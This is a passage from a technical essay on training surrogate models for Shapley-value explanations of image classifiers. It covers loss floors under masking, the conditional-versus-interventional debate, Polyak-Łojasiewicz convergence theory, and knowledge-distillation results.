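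The contributions add up to 0.184 nats, which is the lowest loss the surrogate can reach. A surrogate that always returned 0.5 would have a loss of 0.368 nats, and training could remove half of it.

The floor is also the average information about the original model's prediction that the hidden features hold and the visible ones don't. Suppose we draw a class at random using the original model's probabilities. Our uncertainty about the class, measured by entropy, is 0.693 nats without $x_1$ and 0.325 nats with it. The difference is 0.368 nats, and since half of all masks hide $x_1$, the floor is 0.184 nats.

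A table with a cell for every pattern can reach the floor, but a real network may be unable to. The minimum $\mathcal{L}^\star$ in the corrected theorem is therefore at least as high as the floor.

### How high is the floor?

The floor on the divergence is zero only if the original model gives the same output for every input. The empty mask hides everything, so all inputs look identical to the surrogate and it has to give them all the same output. ViT Shapley's sampling rule gives the empty mask a positive probability, so the floor is above zero for any classifier whose output varies.

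For an image classifier, the empty mask adds little to the floor. An image with 196 patches has 197 equally likely mask sizes. If the classifier is almost certain about every image and the images fall evenly into ten classes, the surrogate's best output for an empty mask is 0.1 for each class. The divergence is then about $\ln 10=2.303$ nats, which contributes $2.303/197$, or 0.012 nats, to the floor. Masks that show only a few patches also contribute. For instance, if fewer than ten patches gave no clue about the class, the floor would be at least 0.117 nats.

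These figures depend on the rule for drawing masks, even though the best surrogate does not. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues note that any rule should work in principle, as long as every mask has some chance of appearing. They draw the mask size first because, with many features, including each one with probability one half would nearly always show about half of them. A surrogate trained that way would almost never see an empty mask, and its floor would be lower because its task is easier. Surrogate losses from papers with different mask rules are therefore not comparable.

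Frye and colleagues measured the floor, or lowest possible error, directly, using squared error instead of KL divergence. Their model predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, mostly about other drugs. These features have only 1,024 combinations, so the researchers could estimate the conditional averages by looking up matching people in the data. The floor was 0.0436 and their trained surrogate reached 0.0441, so about 99 percent of its error was unavoidable. They had no floor for their other three datasets, including census data, where we can't tell how much of the surrogate's 0.0250 error better training could have removed.

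A terrible surrogate can still have a low loss. If the original model in the running example were much less confident, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the floor would fall to 0.010. A surrogate that reverses the effect of $x_1$, returning 0.4 where it should return 0.6 and vice versa, would then have a loss of 0.051 nats. That is well below the 0.184 of a perfect surrogate for the confident model, although every non-zero score the reversed surrogate produces has the wrong sign.

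### Zero divergence would leave nothing to explain

If the loss really shrank to zero, as the bound printed in *Gnothi Seauton* implies, the explanations would disappear.

A surrogate with zero loss would return $f(x)$ for every mask, including the empty one. Revealing a feature would then never change the output, so every Shapley value would be zero.

In the running example, the best surrogate's scores for the input (1, 1) are again (0.4, 0), which sensibly describe a model that uses only $x_1$. If the divergence were zero, the scores would be (0, 0).

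So a better method could not remove the floor, because Shapley scores divide up a difference that the surrogate cannot predict from an empty input. The scores add up to the output with everything visible minus the output with nothing visible. For the best surrogate, this difference is $f_y(x)$ minus its average over the data. The empty mask's contribution to the floor measures the same difference, in nats.

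In practice, a surrogate with enough capacity could get close to zero loss on its training data by recognising each image from any single visible patch. It could do this if every patch appeared in only one training image, which is roughly true of photographs. It would then return the right $f(x)$ unless every patch was hidden. With ten balanced classes and a near-certain classifier, its training loss would be about 0.012 nats. But the first patch revealed would produce the whole change in output, whichever patch it was, so all 196 patches would get equal scores of about 0.0046 for the true class, wherever the object was.

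Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) describe this effect in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, for explanations that compute conditional averages directly from a table of training data. If none of an input's feature values occurs elsewhere in the table, all its features get the same score. A tiny amount of noise in continuous data is enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi tried treating nearby values as matches, which helped, but the scores then depended on a distance threshold that they had no principled way to choose. A neural surrogate does this smoothing implicitly, through its architecture and when training stops. AutoGnothi keeps the version with the lowest validation loss, which guards against outright memorisation. Still, the conditional average we want is over all the images that might have occurred, and the surrogate only approximates it by generalising from a few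 thousand.

### Credit for a feature that the model does not use

The conditional average has given reasonable scores so far, but it can go wrong if we change the running example so that $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. The original model still uses only $x_1$.

A surrogate that receives only $x_2$ can now infer $x_1$, so its optimal output when $x_2=1$ is 0.9 instead of 0.5. Whichever feature is revealed first raises the output by 0.4, and the other adds nothing. The Shapley values for the input (1, 1) are therefore (0.2, 0.2), which gives half the credit to $x_2$, even though it has no effect on the original model's output.

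We can also fill in the hidden features by drawing them from their usual distribution, ignoring the visible ones. This gives the interventional average, so called because we set some of the model's inputs by hand and let the rest vary as they normally would. With $x_2$ set to 1, $x_1$ would still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the average output would be 0.5.

| Visible features | Conditional average | Interventional average |
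|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley values** | **(0.2, 0.2)** | **(0.4, 0)** |

Minimising the surrogate loss leads to the conditional average, which is the same as the interventional average when the features are independent but can differ when they are not. In the copied-feature example, the lowest possible loss is 0.123 nats, because only the empty mask hides information needed to predict the black box's output. A surrogate that returned the interventional averages would have a loss of 0.184 nats, so training would push it away from them.

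Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about which average an explanation should use.

### The case for interventional averages

The copied feature comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who use it with a slightly simpler model in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Their main argument is causal. They distinguish a real-world feature, such as a person's actual income, from the number entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the program's output, regardless of how the real features affect each other. To find out how much an entry matters, we should therefore ask what happens when we change it, and changing one entry does not change the others. This leads to the interventional average, which requires no knowledge of the causal relations between the real features.

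This argument conflicted with the theoretical justification for SHAP, the software package that popularized Shapley values in machine learning. The justification used conditional averages, but the software approximated them with interventional ones, which are much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional averages were the correct ones to use, and that attempts to "improve" the software by estimating conditional averages more accurately were a mistake.

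Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position from the axioms. One appeal of the Shapley value is that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. But this applies to the game $v$, and we wanted it for the model $f$. In the copied-feature example, $x_2$ does add something to the game, because seeing it raises the conditional average from 0.5 to 0.9. The explanation therefore credits a feature the model doesn't use, even though the axiom holds. The same happened with real data when they trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still received non-zero conditional scores.

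They propose replacing each hidden feature with its value in one chosen reference input, called a baseline. Averaging the scores over baselines drawn at random from the data gives the interventional values.

### The case for conditional averages

Interventional averages depend on the model's output for unrealistic inputs, such as spliced digits, and Frye and colleagues regard this as the clearest reason to avoid them.

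One test of this used synthetic data with a known right answer. Each dataset had 10,000 points with 20 features. In normal points, all the features varied around the same value, either 0 or 1. In the one percent that were outliers, the first five features varied around the opposite value to the rest. An outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest scores. Interventional scores failed in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise and in two thirds when it had the most. They failed because they mix features from different points, which itself creates outliers. Conditional scores failed far less often.

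The result is less decisive than it looks, because the test assumes that the correct explanation is the reason the point is unusual in the data. The interventional scores don't give that reason, but they accurately describe the function, since the detector does treat those artificial points as outliers. Someone who sides with Janzing and colleagues could accept these findings but disagree with the test's definition of a correct explanation.

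Concealment is a harder case for the side that favors interventional scores. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when they switched the entry for sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 percent of people and was just as accurate. Its average interventional score for sex was zero, while the conditional scores barely changed. If the first network's decisions were biased, so were the second's, but the interventional scores no longer showed the bias.

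The copied-feature example is a small case of the same result. A second model that uses $x_2$ where the original uses $x_1$ agrees with the original on every input that can occur, but its interventional scores for (1, 1) are (0, 0.4) instead of (0.4, 0). The conditional scores are (0.2, 0.2) for both models.

The conditional average also follows from probability theory if we read the model's output as the probability of a label given all the features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert et al.) proves that the conditional average is then the only value the laws of probability allow for the label's probability given some of the features. The proof is a few lines of summing over the hidden features. But if we think of the classifier as a machine that produces a number, the laws of probability don't constrain what it would produce for a strange input.

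### Does the purpose settle it?

Both sides appeal to fairness, but they worry about opposite mistakes. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a model that doesn't use a feature an analyst has prohibited, yet a conditional score suggests that it does. In the census experiment, an interventional score makes a model look fair when its decisions have hardly changed. An auditor who asks whether sex enters the calculation needs interventional scores. Conditional scores are more useful for checking whether the predictions carry information about sex, although a high score doesn't prove that the model reconstructs sex from other features. Sex may be correlated with something that the model has good reason to use.

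Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this is true in general and that neither average is right for every purpose. They give an example of each.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked every applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in rank order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because for a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the change from setting it to its average. The example still illustrates the purpose well, since a rejected applicant wants to know which changes would alter the bank's decision.

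In the other example, the researcher cares about the biology rather than the model. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They predicted the response with a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the one it picks may not be one that affects the response. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by interventional scores. Interventional scores also improved when Chen and colleagues switched to a type of linear model that shares weight among correlated genes.

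Choosing between the two averages by purpose seems right to me, but it usually favors the one that is true to the model. Chen and colleagues call being true to the model "the best choice for most applications of explainable AI", because the purpose of those applications is to explain the model.

The field has not settled on whether conditional or interventional Shapley values should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for tree-based models, default to the interventional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two as answers to different questions and asks authors to name the one they compute.

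The loss used to train surrogates in ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi is minimised when the surrogate outputs the original model's average prediction over images that share the visible patches. Suppose an image classifier recognises parachutes by the canopy alone and its output doesn't depend on the sky. Parachutes usually appear against the sky, so a perfect surrogate that receives only patches of sky will raise its probability for "parachute", and those patches can receive positive scores. This would mislead a user who wants to know which patches the classifier relies on, and further training would not help. Interventional scores would avoid this problem, but computing them means pasting the visible patches into unrelated photographs and running the original model on the result, which surrogates were introduced to avoid.

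## What can be proved about gradient descent on a real network?

The corrected theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which no real network has. But the proof uses strong convexity only to show that the gradient is large whenever the loss is far from its minimum, so we can assume that property directly instead.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

A loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with constant $\mu>0$ if, at every setting of the parameters,

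$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal L(\beta)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\big(\mathcal L(\beta)-\mathcal L^\star\big).$$

The loss must then be at its global minimum wherever the gradient is zero. It may have many minimisers and may curve downward between them.

The convergence proof is the earlier one, with this condition in place of strong convexity. Let $M$ again be the largest curvature of the loss. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ lowers the loss by $\alpha\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$ to first order, and curvature can take back at most $\tfrac{M\alpha^2}{2}\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$. If $\alpha\le 1/M$, at least half of the decrease survives, and the PL condition turns the squared gradient into excess loss:

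$$\mathcal L(\beta_{k+1})\ \le\ \mathcal L(\beta_k)-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\nabla\mathcal L(\beta_k)\|^2\ \le\ \mathcal L(\beta_k)-\mu\alpha\big(\mathcal L(\beta_k)-\mathcal L^\star\big).$$

Subtracting $\mathcal L^\star$ from both ends and repeating $t$ times gives

$$\mathcal L(\beta_t)-\mathcal L^\star\ \le\ (1-\mu\alpha)^t\big(\mathcal L(\beta_0)-\mathcal L^\star\big).$$

This is the same rate as before. Karimi and colleagues prove it for $\alpha=1/M$ and remark that their proof is simpler than the usual one for strongly convex functions.

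They give $x^2+3\sin^2x$ as an example of a nonconvex function that satisfies the condition, with $\mu=1/32$. Its largest curvature is 8, so the theorem allows a step size of 1/8 and guarantees that each update removes at least 1/256 of the excess loss. Starting from $x=3$, eight updates reduce the function from 9.06 to about 0.001, although the theorem guarantees only a 3 percent reduction. The guaranteed rate is a worst case over all starting points, so a particular run can be much faster.

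Deep networks do not satisfy the PL condition everywhere because, as Karimi and colleagues note, these networks typically have points where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum. The best we can hope for is that the condition holds in the region that training passes through.

### How the starting point decides the rate and the result

The product of two weights is enough to show this. Let $\mathcal L=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, which is zero along the whole curve $ab=1$. Half the squared gradient norm equals $(a^2+b^2)\mathcal L$, so the PL condition holds with constant $\mu$ in any region where $a^2+b^2\ge\mu$. The condition fails at $a=b=0$, where the gradient is zero but the loss is 0.5. The table shows gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 from three starting points.

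| Start $(a,b)$ | $a^2+b^2$ at the start | Updates to cut the loss a hundredfold | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 5 | (2.04, 0.49) |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 42 | (1.00, 1.00) |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | never | (0, 0) |

The first two runs start with the same loss, which approaches zero in both, but at different speeds and with different final weights. The third starts in a region where the condition holds, then runs into the one point where it fails. Proving convergence therefore requires showing that the condition holds along the whole path.

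### Very wide networks

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, do this for networks whose layers are wide enough. Their main tool is the tangent kernel. Each training input has a gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, and the kernel $K$ is the table of dot products between these gradients, with one row and one column per training input. For a squared-error loss with a minimum of zero, the PL condition holds with $\mu$ equal to the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. In the two-weight example, the output $ab$ has gradient $(b,a)$, so the kernel is the single number $a^2+b^2$.

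If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive, a change in the weights can move any one training output without moving the others, so gradient descent cannot get stuck short of a perfect fit. Earlier work had shown that the eigenvalue is positive at a random starting point when the network is wide and the training inputs are not degenerate. Liu and colleagues show that it stays positive near that point. In a wide network with a linear output layer, the second derivatives of the output shrink as one over the square root of the width, so the kernel barely changes within a ball of fixed radius around the start. The result also extends to output layers that apply a smooth function with a slope bounded away from zero.

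The ball also has to be large enough to contain the whole run. If the condition holds with constant $\mu$ within a distance

$$R=\frac{2\,G\,\|\text{initial error}\|}{\mu}$$

of the start, where $G$ limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights, then the ball contains an exact fit, and gradient descent with a small enough step reaches one at the rate $(1-\mu\alpha)^t$. A larger initial error or a smaller $\mu$ requires a larger ball.

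The starting point thus sets the convergence rate, through the kernel's smallest eigenvalue there, and largely determines the solution. A wide network is almost a linear function of its weights over such a short distance, and gradient descent on a linear model ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point $\beta_0$.

These theorems require enormous widths. For a network with $H$ hidden layers and $n$ training inputs, the sufficient width grows like $nR^{6H+2}$. With twelve hidden layers, doubling the radius $R$ multiplies it by $2^{74}$, or about $2\times10^{22}$. A narrower network may still converge, but the theorem does not guarantee it. AutoGnothi's side network is far narrower, at 96 numbers per token. It is also a transformer, while the theorems cover fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. The theorems also assume that training starts from random weights, and AutoGnothi's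 surrogate training does not.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the loss of a network with many more weights than numbers to fit is not convex even near a minimum. The weights that fit the data exactly form a curved surface, like the curve $ab=1$, whereas the minimisers of a convex function always form a convex set.

### Masking rules out a minimum of zero

The wide-network results assume that the network can fit every training target exactly. A surrogate trained on masked inputs cannot do this when two inputs are identical after masking but have different targets. The tangent kernel then has two identical rows, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero at every width.

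The PL condition itself allows a positive minimum, because it concerns the excess loss, but it is hard to verify. *Fit without fear* (2021), a review of the mathematics of deep learning, calls the condition "non-local" and suggests that this may be why optimisation theory has used it so little. Checking it at one point requires knowing $\mathcal L^\star$, which depends on the whole loss surface. The kernel gives a local test when the minimum is known to be zero, but for a surrogate $\mathcal L^\star$ is usually unknown.

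Liu and colleagues also have a relaxed version of the condition for networks that cannot fit everything. It requires $\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2\ge\mu\mathcal L$ only where the loss is at least some threshold $\varepsilon$, and guarantees a geometric rate until the loss falls below $\varepsilon$. We could set the threshold just above the minimum, but $\mu$ would then be small, which weakens the guarantee. For the quadratic loss with a minimum of 0.184 and a curvature of 1, a threshold of 0.19 gives $\mu=0.03$, and 0.185 gives $\mu=0.005$. Liu and colleagues prove convergence under the relaxed condition, but do not prove that real networks satisfy it.

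Another option is to merge identical masked inputs and replace their targets with the average. The distance from that average has a minimum of zero if the network is flexible enough. However, photographs almost never share patches, so in a finite training set only the fully masked images would merge. A network wide enough for the theorem would then fit every other masked image to its own target. Guaranteeing the lowest training loss would therefore guarantee the memorising surrogate, which is the wrong one because its scores can be the same for every patch.

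AutoGnothi's side network is probably too small for this. ImageNette has ten classes, so the network has to match nine free probabilities for each masked image. With one new mask per image in each of the 50 epochs, it would have about 4.3 million numbers to fit and only 2.2 million weights. When there are fewer weights than numbers to fit, the tangent kernel always has a zero eigenvalue.

### What a student recovers from its teacher

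Distillation means training one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the surrogate is the student and the original model is the teacher. Distillation theorems concern students that receive the full input, so there is no loss floor.

The most exact result is for linear models. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) analyzes a teacher that returns $\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $w_*$ is a vector of $d$ weights. The student has the same form, starts with all weights at zero, and trains on the teacher's probabilities for $n$ random inputs. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and runs forever. The student recovers $w_*$ exactly if $n\ge d$, and otherwise recovers the projection of $w_*$ onto the span of the training inputs.

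Every gradient is a combination of training inputs, so the weights never move in any other direction. Suppose the teacher's weights are (2, 1) and the only training input is (1, 0). A student that starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 0), and one that starts at (0, 5) ends at (2, 5). Both match the teacher exactly on the training input, but for the input (0, 1) the teacher returns 0.73, the first student returns 0.50 and the second returns 0.99. Someone who reads the weights as an explanation would conclude from the first student that the second feature has no effect, and from the second student that it matters more than the first feature.

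Phuong and Lampert ran a version of this test on handwritten zeros and ones, with 784 pixels per image and only 100 training images. They took the student found by gradient descent and added random weights in directions that the training images did not span. This left the training loss unchanged, but the student generally disagreed with the teacher more often on new images as they added more. They also extended the theorem to deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices. The initial weights of these networks must be small but not zero, because at zero every gradient vanishes, and with too little data the student ends near the projection instead of exactly on it.

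Their proof shows where an argument about weights can validly use strong convexity. The student's loss is strongly convex along the directions that the data span, within the region that training visits, and this is enough for a linear model.

*Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (Ji and Zhu, 2020) extends the analysis to networks so wide that a linear approximation around their initial weights describes them, and bounds the probability that student and teacher predict different classes. Let $\bar\alpha_n$ be the angle between the weight change that the student learns from $n$ examples and the one that would reproduce the teacher on every input. The two models can disagree only on inputs within an angle of $\bar\alpha_n$ of the decision boundary, so the probability of disagreement is at most the share of such inputs.

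The bound assumes that the student is wide, that it is expressive enough to represent the teacher, and that training runs to convergence. Convergence had been proved for squared error, and Ji and Zhu write that they "believe this holds true for distillation loss". They also show that the Phuong-Lampert bound for small samples becomes useless for wide networks. It relies on some training input pointing in roughly the same direction as the ideal weight change, but in a space with millions of dimensions nearly all inputs are almost perpendicular to that change. The bound is then 1, which no probability can exceed. Ji and Zhu acknowledge that their own bound is also loose when there are few examples.

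Agreement on the predicted class is a weak requirement for a surrogate. If the original model gives a class a probability of 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.51, they agree on the class, but the KL divergence is 0.62 nats. This gap matters for explanations because Shapley values depend on the probabilities.

### Step size

On a quadratic with curvature $\lambda$, each update multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\alpha\lambda$. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if $\alpha$ is below $2/\lambda$ for the largest curvature. The theorem's condition, $\alpha\le1/M$, limits the step size to half that value.

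Real training does not stay within even the looser limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It tended to rise to about $2/\alpha$ and then hover there, so the curvature depended on the step size. The loss rose and fell between updates but decreased over longer stretches. The first inequality in the PL proof therefore does not hold, because it requires the loss to fall at every update. The networks still trained well, but the theorem does not explain why.

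One remedy is to choose the step size during training. At each update, *AutoGD* (Surjanovic, Bouchard-Côté and Campbell, 2025) tries half the current step size, the current size and double it. It keeps the one that lowers the loss most, or leaves the weights unchanged if none lowers it enough. Under the PL condition, this gives a geometric rate without prior knowledge of $M$ or $\mu$. With the default settings, the guaranteed rate is about a third of the rate for the ideal fixed step. The theorem assumes that the loss along each gradient direction falls and then rises at most once. The algorithm also needs exact loss values, which training in batches does not provide.

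Batches also add noise. For a constant step size below $1/(2\mu)$, Karimi and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(\beta_t)-\mathcal L^\star\big]\ \le\ (1-2\mu\alpha)^t\big(\mathcal L(\beta_0)-\mathcal L^\star\big)+\frac{MC^2\alpha}{4\mu},$$

where $C^2$ is a limit on the average squared size of a batch's gradient. The last term does not depend on $t$. Halving the step size halves it but roughly doubles the number of updates needed to shrink the first term. A step size that decreases on a suitable schedule removes this noise floor, but the guaranteed error then falls only in proportion to $1/t$.

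If a network can fit every example exactly, every batch gradient is zero at the minimum, so there is no gradient noise there. Masked training rules out an exact fit, so the loss floor makes the optimisation noisier as well as limiting the final loss. In the running example, when $x_1$ is hidden, the conflicting targets keep pushing the output away from its best value. If the table stores a logit for that cell and updates it one example at a time with step size $\alpha$, the excess loss in the cell settles at about $0.04\alpha$ nats, or 0.004 nats for $\alpha = 0.1$.

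### What the smallest eigenvalues look like

The convergence rate depends on the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, which AutoGnothi assumes is positive. Measurements contradict this assumption. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022), Park and Kim found many negative Hessian eigenvalues in vision transformers but only a few in a ResNet, a standard convolutional network.

The Hessian inevitably has near-zero eigenvalues when a network has more weights than target values to fit. Liu and colleagues show that at an exact fit with squared error, it has at least as many zero eigenvalues as surplus weights.

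Neither finding rules out the PL condition. The function $x^2+3\sin^2x$ has a curvature of −4 at $x=\pi/2$ and still satisfies the condition. So does $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ near its curve of minima, where one direction is flat. A measured Hessian spectrum can rule out strong convexity, but it cannot establish whether the weaker PL condition holds along a training run.

### What early stopping leaves unlearned

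A model learns some parts of a function much earlier than others, which a single rate $\mu$ does not capture. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon et al., 2023) derives this for linear regression under gradient flow. Inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and each direction has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that measures this variation. After training for time $\tau$ (step size times number of updates), the model has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$ of its final weight in that direction.

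When a student is trained on a teacher that itself stopped early, the fractions they learn multiply. Suppose both models train for $\tau=3$, with a strong direction at $\lambda=1$ and a weak one at $\lambda=0.1$. The teacher reaches 95 percent of the weight it would reach with full training in the strong direction and 26 percent in the weak one. The student reaches those same fractions of the teacher's weights, so it ends up with 90 percent and 7 percent of the fully trained weights.

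Nagarajan and colleagues rule out the possibility that the student is simply less trained by comparing it with the teacher at moments when both have learned the strong direction equally well. The teacher passed 90 percent of the strong direction at $\tau=2.33$, when it had learned 21 percent of the weak direction, three times as much as the student had when it reached the same point. Their theorem states that in such a comparison the student's weight in the weaker direction is always smaller than the teacher's. They found a similar bias in experiments on small neural networks, and they connect it to a tendency of students to exaggerate their teacher's confidence.

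This error is systematic, and averaging over inputs can hide it. If a rare feature strongly affects the original model's output, a surrogate whose training stops early will understate that effect, but the average divergence will stay small because few inputs contain the feature.

### The full error budget

Optimisation theorems bound how far training is from the lowest training loss. A bound on the divergence between the original model and its surrogate needs more terms. Write $\widehat{\mathcal L}$ for the average loss on the training set, $\widehat{\mathcal L}^\star$ for its minimum, and $\beta^\star$ for the weights with the lowest loss $\mathcal L^\star$ on the whole distribution. Then

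$$\mathcal L(\beta_t)\ \le\ \underbrace{\mathcal L_{\text{floor}}}_{\text{hidden features}}+\underbrace{\mathcal L^\star-\mathcal L_{\text{floor}}}_{\text{capacity}}+\underbrace{\widehat{\mathcal L}(\beta_t)-\widehat{\mathcal L}^\star}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{\big[\mathcal L(\beta_t)-\widehat{\mathcal L}(\beta_t)\big]+\big[\widehat{\mathcal L}(\beta^\star)-\mathcal L(\beta^\star)\big]}_{\text{finite data}}.$$

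This follows from adding and subtracting the same quantities and noting that $\widehat{\mathcal L}^\star$ cannot exceed $\widehat{\mathcal L}(\beta^\star)$. The argument does not require convexity. The step size, number of updates and starting point affect the optimisation term directly, and they affect the finite-data term by determining which of many similar fits training reaches.

In the running example, a table with nine free cells has no capacity error. If the surrogate could only return probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, it would return 0.8 where it should return 0.9, which would add 0.018 nats of error that more training or data could not remove.

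Finite data matter in the three cells where $x_1$ is hidden, because the surrogate must estimate the average of two different targets there. With $N$ examples in a cell, the error in this estimate adds about $0.32/N$ nats to that cell's loss. With 100 masked inputs in total, an exactly fitted table would be about 0.01 nats above its best possible loss. The six cells where $x_1$ is shown need only one example each, because the target is constant within each cell.

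For real networks, the finite-data term is the hardest to bound. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) bounds a student's generalisation error using the teacher's generalisation error and a "distillation divergence", a KL divergence between the two learning processes rather than between the two models' predictions. According to the bound, a student generalises well when its training stays close to the teacher's. This condition is natural when the two models are similar, but it seems harder to evaluate for a small side network that learns from masked images when its teacher learned from whole ones.

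The validation loss estimates only the sum of these terms. A high loss may mean that the hidden patches hold a lot of information, which is harmless, or that the surrogate is too small.

### Assumptions stated openly

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) state the assumptions behind their surrogate guarantee in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In the paper's method, xFedAlign, each participant also trains a small surrogate of the model and computes feature scores from it. The surrogate receives the full input, so the loss floor is zero.

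Their fidelity lemma states that any surrogate with the lowest possible loss matches the model exactly on the participant's data distribution. It assumes that the surrogate class contains an exact match, which makes the capacity term zero. The optimisation and finite-data terms do not appear because the lemma concerns the minimum of the loss over the whole distribution. With all four terms gone, the conclusion follows almost immediately.

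The assumption of an exact match is strong for the networks in the paper. On handwritten digits, the surrogate has about 10,000 parameters, while the model it imitates has about 1.2 million. The lemma also requires the exactly matching surrogate to minimise the penalty that keeps the surrogate simple. If that penalty is the usual sum of the weights' absolute values, only a surrogate with all weights at zero minimises it, and that surrogate ignores its input.

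A second lemma, on stability, assumes that the surrogate's loss is strongly convex in its parameters and concludes that small changes in the shared explanation produce only small changes in each participant's scores. AutoGnothi's proof claims to derive strong convexity, but this lemma states it as an assumption, so readers at least know what to check. The assumption could hold for a linear surrogate with a squared penalty on its weights, though such a surrogate is unlikely to match a convolutional network exactly.

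The paper's convergence theorem shows that the gradient with respect to the shared model's parameters tends to zero. This does not establish that the surrogate reaches a global minimum, which the fidelity lemma requires. A PL condition on the surrogate's loss could help close that gap, but the paper does not assume one.

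## How closely do trained surrogates match their originals in practice?

A surrogate that receives the whole input and has the same architecture as the original model can match it perfectly, because it could have the same weights. There is no loss floor or capacity error, so any divergence comes from training or limited data. Distillation researchers have tested this case many times, and the match is often poor.

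### Copying a network of the same design

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained student models on their teachers' outputs, without the true labels. They measured top-1 agreement, the share of new inputs for which student and teacher predict the same class.

Their easy case was LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, on handwritten digits. They trained the teacher on only 200 images, which kept its accuracy to 84 to 86 percent. Fully trained networks would nearly all be right, and would agree for that reason alone. They then trained the students on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough images, the students agreed with the teacher more than 99 percent of the time, so they had copied most of its mistakes too.

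The same method did much worse with the deeper network ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data, the student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80 percent of test images. With little data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it was not a perfect copy, and its accuracy fell as agreement rose.

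They found similar gaps elsewhere. Some of the teachers in the table are ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks.

| Data | Teacher | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | one ResNet-20 | 77.2% | 0.836 |
| ImageNet | one ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet | five ResNet-50s | 88.4% | 0.142 |
| IMDB film reviews | one text network | 86.5% | 0.124 |
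| IMDB film reviews | five text networks | 90.8% | 0.052 |

A divergence of 0.836 nats would result if the teacher gave one class a probability of 1 and the student gave it 0.43. Ensembles were easier to copy, perhaps because averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes.

Even these agreement figures overstate how much the students learned from their teachers, because two good classifiers agree whenever both are right. To measure this effect, Stanton and colleagues trained more students in the same way from an unrelated teacher. In the ensemble experiments on CIFAR-100, these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

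### Too little data, or failed training?

One possible cause is that a student can match the teacher on all the training images and still differ elsewhere. Stanton and colleagues tested this by giving students more varied images. The teacher was an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks. With ordinary flips and crops, agreement on test images reached 84.5 percent at a temperature of 4, a setting that flattens both models' probabilities during training so that unlikely classes count for more. The best alternative, which blended pairs of images, reached only 86 percent. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers made agreement worse.

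They also checked whether reusing the teacher's training images hurts agreement, since the teacher's outputs may be unusually confident on those images. They trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and students on that half, the other half or both. Students trained on the half their teachers had not seen matched them better than students trained on the teachers' half, but the best agreement in the experiment was about 85 percent.

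Since more data helped so little, they looked at agreement on the training images. With flips and crops, a ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly on those images. Agreement fell to 95 percent when the 50,000 synthetic images were added, and to 60 percent with rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, even though the student had the same architecture as its teacher. Yet the student trained with this last combination matched its teacher better on test images than some students that matched much more closely on the training data. In the error budget, varied images reduce the finite-data error but increase the optimisation error.

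Stanton and colleagues used a smaller network, ResNet-20, to study the optimisation failure by itself. They replaced its batch normalisation layers, which store statistics during training and can make two networks with identical weights give different outputs. A student with the teacher's weights was then certain to match the teacher perfectly.

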